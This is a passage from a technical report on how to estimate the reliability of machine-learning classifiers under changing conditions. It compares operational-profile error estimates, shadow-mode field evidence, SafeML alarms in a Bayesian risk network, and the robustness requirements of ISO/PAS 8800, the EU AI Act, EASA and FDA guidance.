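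The count requires a correct label for each cell. If all the labelled examples in a cell share a label, the method uses that label. If their labels differ, the method counts every classifier output in that cell as wrong. If a cell contains no labelled examples, the method uses the label the classifier outputs most often there.

For photographs there are far too many cells to check, so the researchers checked only the cells where inputs are most common. The table compares the resulting estimates with the classifiers' errors on ordinary test data.

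| Data | Error on the ordinary test | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a plane | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.4% |

The estimate for photographs is almost three times the ordinary error because small changes to the pixels often cause misclassification. This would be a useful warning if cameras produced such changes. But the method assumes that every input in a cell is equally likely, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real variation, such as in lighting, may be different.

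The estimate for points on a plane is less believable. The method assumes that the available data represent the operational profile. If they do, the 1.8% error on the ordinary test is already a fair estimate of the error in use. The rule for cells without labelled examples may partly explain why the method's estimate is lower, since a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell counts as right throughout. Zhao and colleagues call this a strong assumption when a classifier does very badly in some regions. They also report an upper limit of 0.49% with 97.5% confidence. Their formula and the variance in their table would instead give about 0.9%, which is still only half the error on the ordinary test. They seem to have used the variance where the formula has its square root.

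In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method further and made it part of a safety case. They trained some classifiers on pictures altered to mislead them. On CIFAR-10, this training almost doubled the error on the ordinary test, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but reduced the estimated error in use. An engineer who looked only at the ordinary test would choose the classifier trained without altered pictures, but might choose the other after using this method. The better choice depends on how often such alterations occur in practice.

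Dong and colleagues suggest basing a requirement for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines on the performance of the human divers it would replace, but they expect that data on the divers may be lacking. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, to work out how often the robot's classifier can be allowed to be wrong.

This method handles shifts well when known kinds of input become more or less common, because engineers can update the weights without new labels. But fog changes a picture so much that it moves to a different cell. Unless engineers have labelled foggy pictures, these pictures fall into cells without labelled examples, where the method relies on the classifier's own answers.

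Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use larger categories that people can understand, such as "rain, low wind, night". They collect evidence from the field by running a component in shadow mode, which means that it processes real inputs but its outputs do not affect the vehicle. In each situation they count successes and failures, and calculate how uncertain the result still is. With two possible outcomes and the usual setting, the formula is

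uncertainty = 2 / (number of observations + 2)

The expected failure rate is the number of failures divided by the same total, plus half the uncertainty. After 998 successes and no failures, the uncertainty is 0.002 and the expected failure rate is 0.1%. In a situation nobody has observed, the uncertainty is 1 and the expected failure rate is 50%.

Suppose all 998 observations come from dry days, which make up 95% of driving, and none from wet nights, which make up the other 5%. Pooling all driving gives an expected failure rate of 0.1%. If engineers weight the two situations separately, they get 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%. Nearly all of this comes from the 50% rate they assume for wet nights before they have any data, so they know to test there next. A different starting assumption would give a different total.

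Herd and colleagues also allow for uncertainty about the situation. If sensor data indicate that it is probably raining, their method divides each observation between the situations in proportion to their probabilities. Someone still has to decide whether each output was a success or a failure, which requires a label or another reliable reference. The method also assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays about the same, so it would miss a new sign design that appears on a dry day.

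### Adding a monitor's alarm to a risk model

The methods described so far estimate how often a classifier fails in general, but a moving vehicle needs an estimate of the current risk. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use SafeML to monitor sign recognition in a column of automated vehicles. They combine SafeML's alarms with other information in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how uncertain conditions influence one another, with probabilities attached to each connection.

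Their system gives the network the recognised sign, SafeML's result, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network calculates probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle should stop relying on sign recognition and switch to a simpler form of cruise control.

| Situation | Probability of "fully safe" | Probability of "critical ML failure" |
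|---|---|---|
| Speed within the recognised limit, no alarm | 42% | 4% |
| Speed within the recognised limit, alarm | 2% | 54% |
| Speed above the recognised limit, alarm | 3% | 42% |

The alarm is enough to make "critical ML failure" the most probable state, even when the speed and distance look safe. Without SafeML, the network gave "fully safe" a 42% probability whether the sign was read correctly or misread, as long as the vehicle's speed was within the recognised limit. Using the alarm is a sensible way to include doubts about a classifier in a decision about the whole vehicle.

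But the 54% follows from the probabilities in the network and does not measure how likely it is that the classifier has misread a sign. The network receives only a yes or no from SafeML, so at a speed within the recognised limit it gives 54% for both a slightly unusual picture and an extremely unusual one. It also gave 54% in a case where the classifier had read the sign correctly. The probabilities in the network should reflect the share of alarms after which the classifier is wrong. That share can be low even with a good monitor. In the earlier example of a classifier that makes 20 errors on 1,000 signs, only 17% of the alarms were justified. Engineers can estimate this share for a particular shift only by counting errors on labelled data from that shift.

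A dynamic risk model can make better use of evidence about robustness, but it cannot produce that evidence. For instance, if the engineers had tested the classifier in fog, they could give the network one probability for an alarm in fog and another for an alarm at a border crossing.

### What laws, standards and guidance require

The rules on robustness differ in their legal force. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, is a voluntary specification for carmakers. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (2024) and the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on medical devices that use AI (2025) explain what the agencies expect from applicants but are not binding.

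| Document | Legal force | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Test the AI component and validate the whole system | Collect field data, re-evaluate the safety argument, and validate again after retraining |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and test against thresholds set in advance | Perform consistently throughout the system's life, and monitor it |
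| European aviation concept paper | Guidance | Verify that the model is stable across its operational design domain and robust in adverse conditions | Monitor whether inputs stay within the limits for which performance is assured |
| US draft guidance on medical devices | Guidance | Test on independent data and report results for subgroups of patients | Plan how to monitor performance |

All four documents cover testing before deployment and monitoring after it, and none treats monitoring as a replacement for testing. They leave manufacturers to justify most of the numbers. ISO explains that uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptable risk, so its specification focuses on how to build a safety argument for each project. For example, a carmaker would have to work out for itself how accurate its sign classifier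 should be in fog. ISO already lists the specification as due for revision.

Carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software. A classifier that misreads a sign in fog may have no such fault, because the computer is running the program as its engineers intended. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise when a working system reaches its limits. It requires engineers to identify "triggering conditions", such as fog, that could expose those limits.

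According to Scholz and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 adds robustness tests for the model, detection of unusual inputs, and validation against the intended operational design domain. Engineers must also reassess their safety assumptions when they update a model. The white paper's example is a neural network that estimates the position of a motor's rotor, so no physical sensor is needed. The network was tested on a small test motor, and according to the white paper, larger applications would require retraining and validation. Ariane's engineers needed the same caution about a new operational profile.

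Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and requires manufacturers to state that accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires manufacturers to test these systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Together, these articles come close to requiring validated robustness. But the Act does not specify which shifts a test must include, so the strength of this requirement will depend largely on technical standards and on how strictly authorities interpret "appropriate".

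Robustness under the Act also covers more than accuracy on shifted data. Article 15 allows manufacturers to achieve it with backup systems or fail-safe plans. A hospital system that hands doubtful cases to a doctor could in principle count as robust, even if its classifier performs poorly on images from a new scanner.

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing whether people are creditworthy, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so even after these dates Article 15 would not apply directly to a sign classifier in a car. But the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules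 for these vehicles.

For aircraft, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* quotes the European agency's definition of the operational design domain. This definition applies to the machine-learning component itself and includes limits on geography and time of day, so the agency could approve an aircraft for night flights but restrict its runway detector to daylight. The agency's guidance is not law, but an applicant who departs from it will probably have to convince the agency that another approach is equally safe.

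In the United States, binding law requires makers of medical devices to get permission before selling them, while guidance describes the evidence that the Food and Drug Administration would like to see. The agency can also approve a plan for future changes to a device. The manufacturer describes how it intends to change the model and validate each new version, and then does not have to apply again for every change the plan covers. Such a plan could cover tuning a model on a hospital's own records, as with the second sepsis model. This arrangement suits data that keep changing because the manufacturer validates each update with a test it chose beforehand.

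SafeML has only a small place in these documents. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method. The citation suggests that people who work on standards know about SafeML, but it does not mean that the specification requires or certifies the method, and it is no evidence that SafeML can establish a classifier's accuracy. A DIN SPEC also ranks below a full German standard, because a small group can publish one without the broad agreement that a standard needs.

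### Can monitoring make up for limited testing?

Safety engineers disagree about how much monitoring can compensate for missing tests. Those who put more trust in monitoring point out that testing has severe limits. Hodge and colleagues note that engineers may not fully know a system's environment when they design it, and that verification done at the design stage may not hold in use. They expect detecting unusual inputs to become more important as vehicles become more autonomous.

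Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) considers a system whose failure rate must be below one in a billion, with 99% confidence, and proposes using a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many tests are needed. With a margin of one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests. A more exact calculation gives about 4.6 billion if the system never fails a test. Labeling even 4.6 billion pictures of signs in fog is impractical, so a manufacturer with such a requirement has to rely partly on other safeguards.

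The best argument for monitoring is that a classifier's accuracy matters less when the system has a safe fallback. If a car reliably detects fog and slows down, it does not need to read signs well in fog. Arshadizadeh and colleagues accept false alarms for a similar reason. The argument is reasonable for one vehicle and an occasional alarm, but less convincing when a shift affects a whole fleet at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did.

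Sceptics reply that a monitor also needs testing. Farhad and colleagues point out that engineers must choose SafeML's threshold and sample size during development, and their way of choosing the threshold requires labels. They write that methods like theirs "will hardly be the silver bullet". The monitor may also measure the wrong thing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* cites work by Guerin and colleagues showing that unusual inputs are at best a rough guide to a model's errors.

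A long period of use without failures may not be enough to show that a system is reliable either. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied how confident people should be in software that has passed every test, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. Engineers usually assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. For example, a car that correctly reads 10,000 signs on the same sunny motorway provides much less evidence of reliability than one that correctly reads 10,000 signs chosen at random from all the roads it will use. They derive more cautious limits that account for doubts about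 independence.

Part of this disagreement disappears once people specify whether they mean the car or the classifier. A tested monitor and a good, tested fallback can make a car safe in fog even if nobody has tested its classifier there, because the car stops using the classifier. The manufacturer still has no reason to trust the classifier's accuracy in fog, and the car does not read signs when visibility is poor. If the manufacturer wants the car to read signs in those conditions, it needs to test the classifier there on labelled data.

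Shadow mode can provide that test on real roads. The manufacturer could approve the classifier for dry daylight, where it has passed, and let it run in fog without the car acting on its outputs. People would label a random sample of the foggy pictures. Because the car ignores the classifier in fog, errors there do no harm, and the labels count as validation before deployment even though the car is already on the road. Once there are enough labels to show that the classifier meets the requirement, the manufacturer can add fog of the density tested to the operational design domain.
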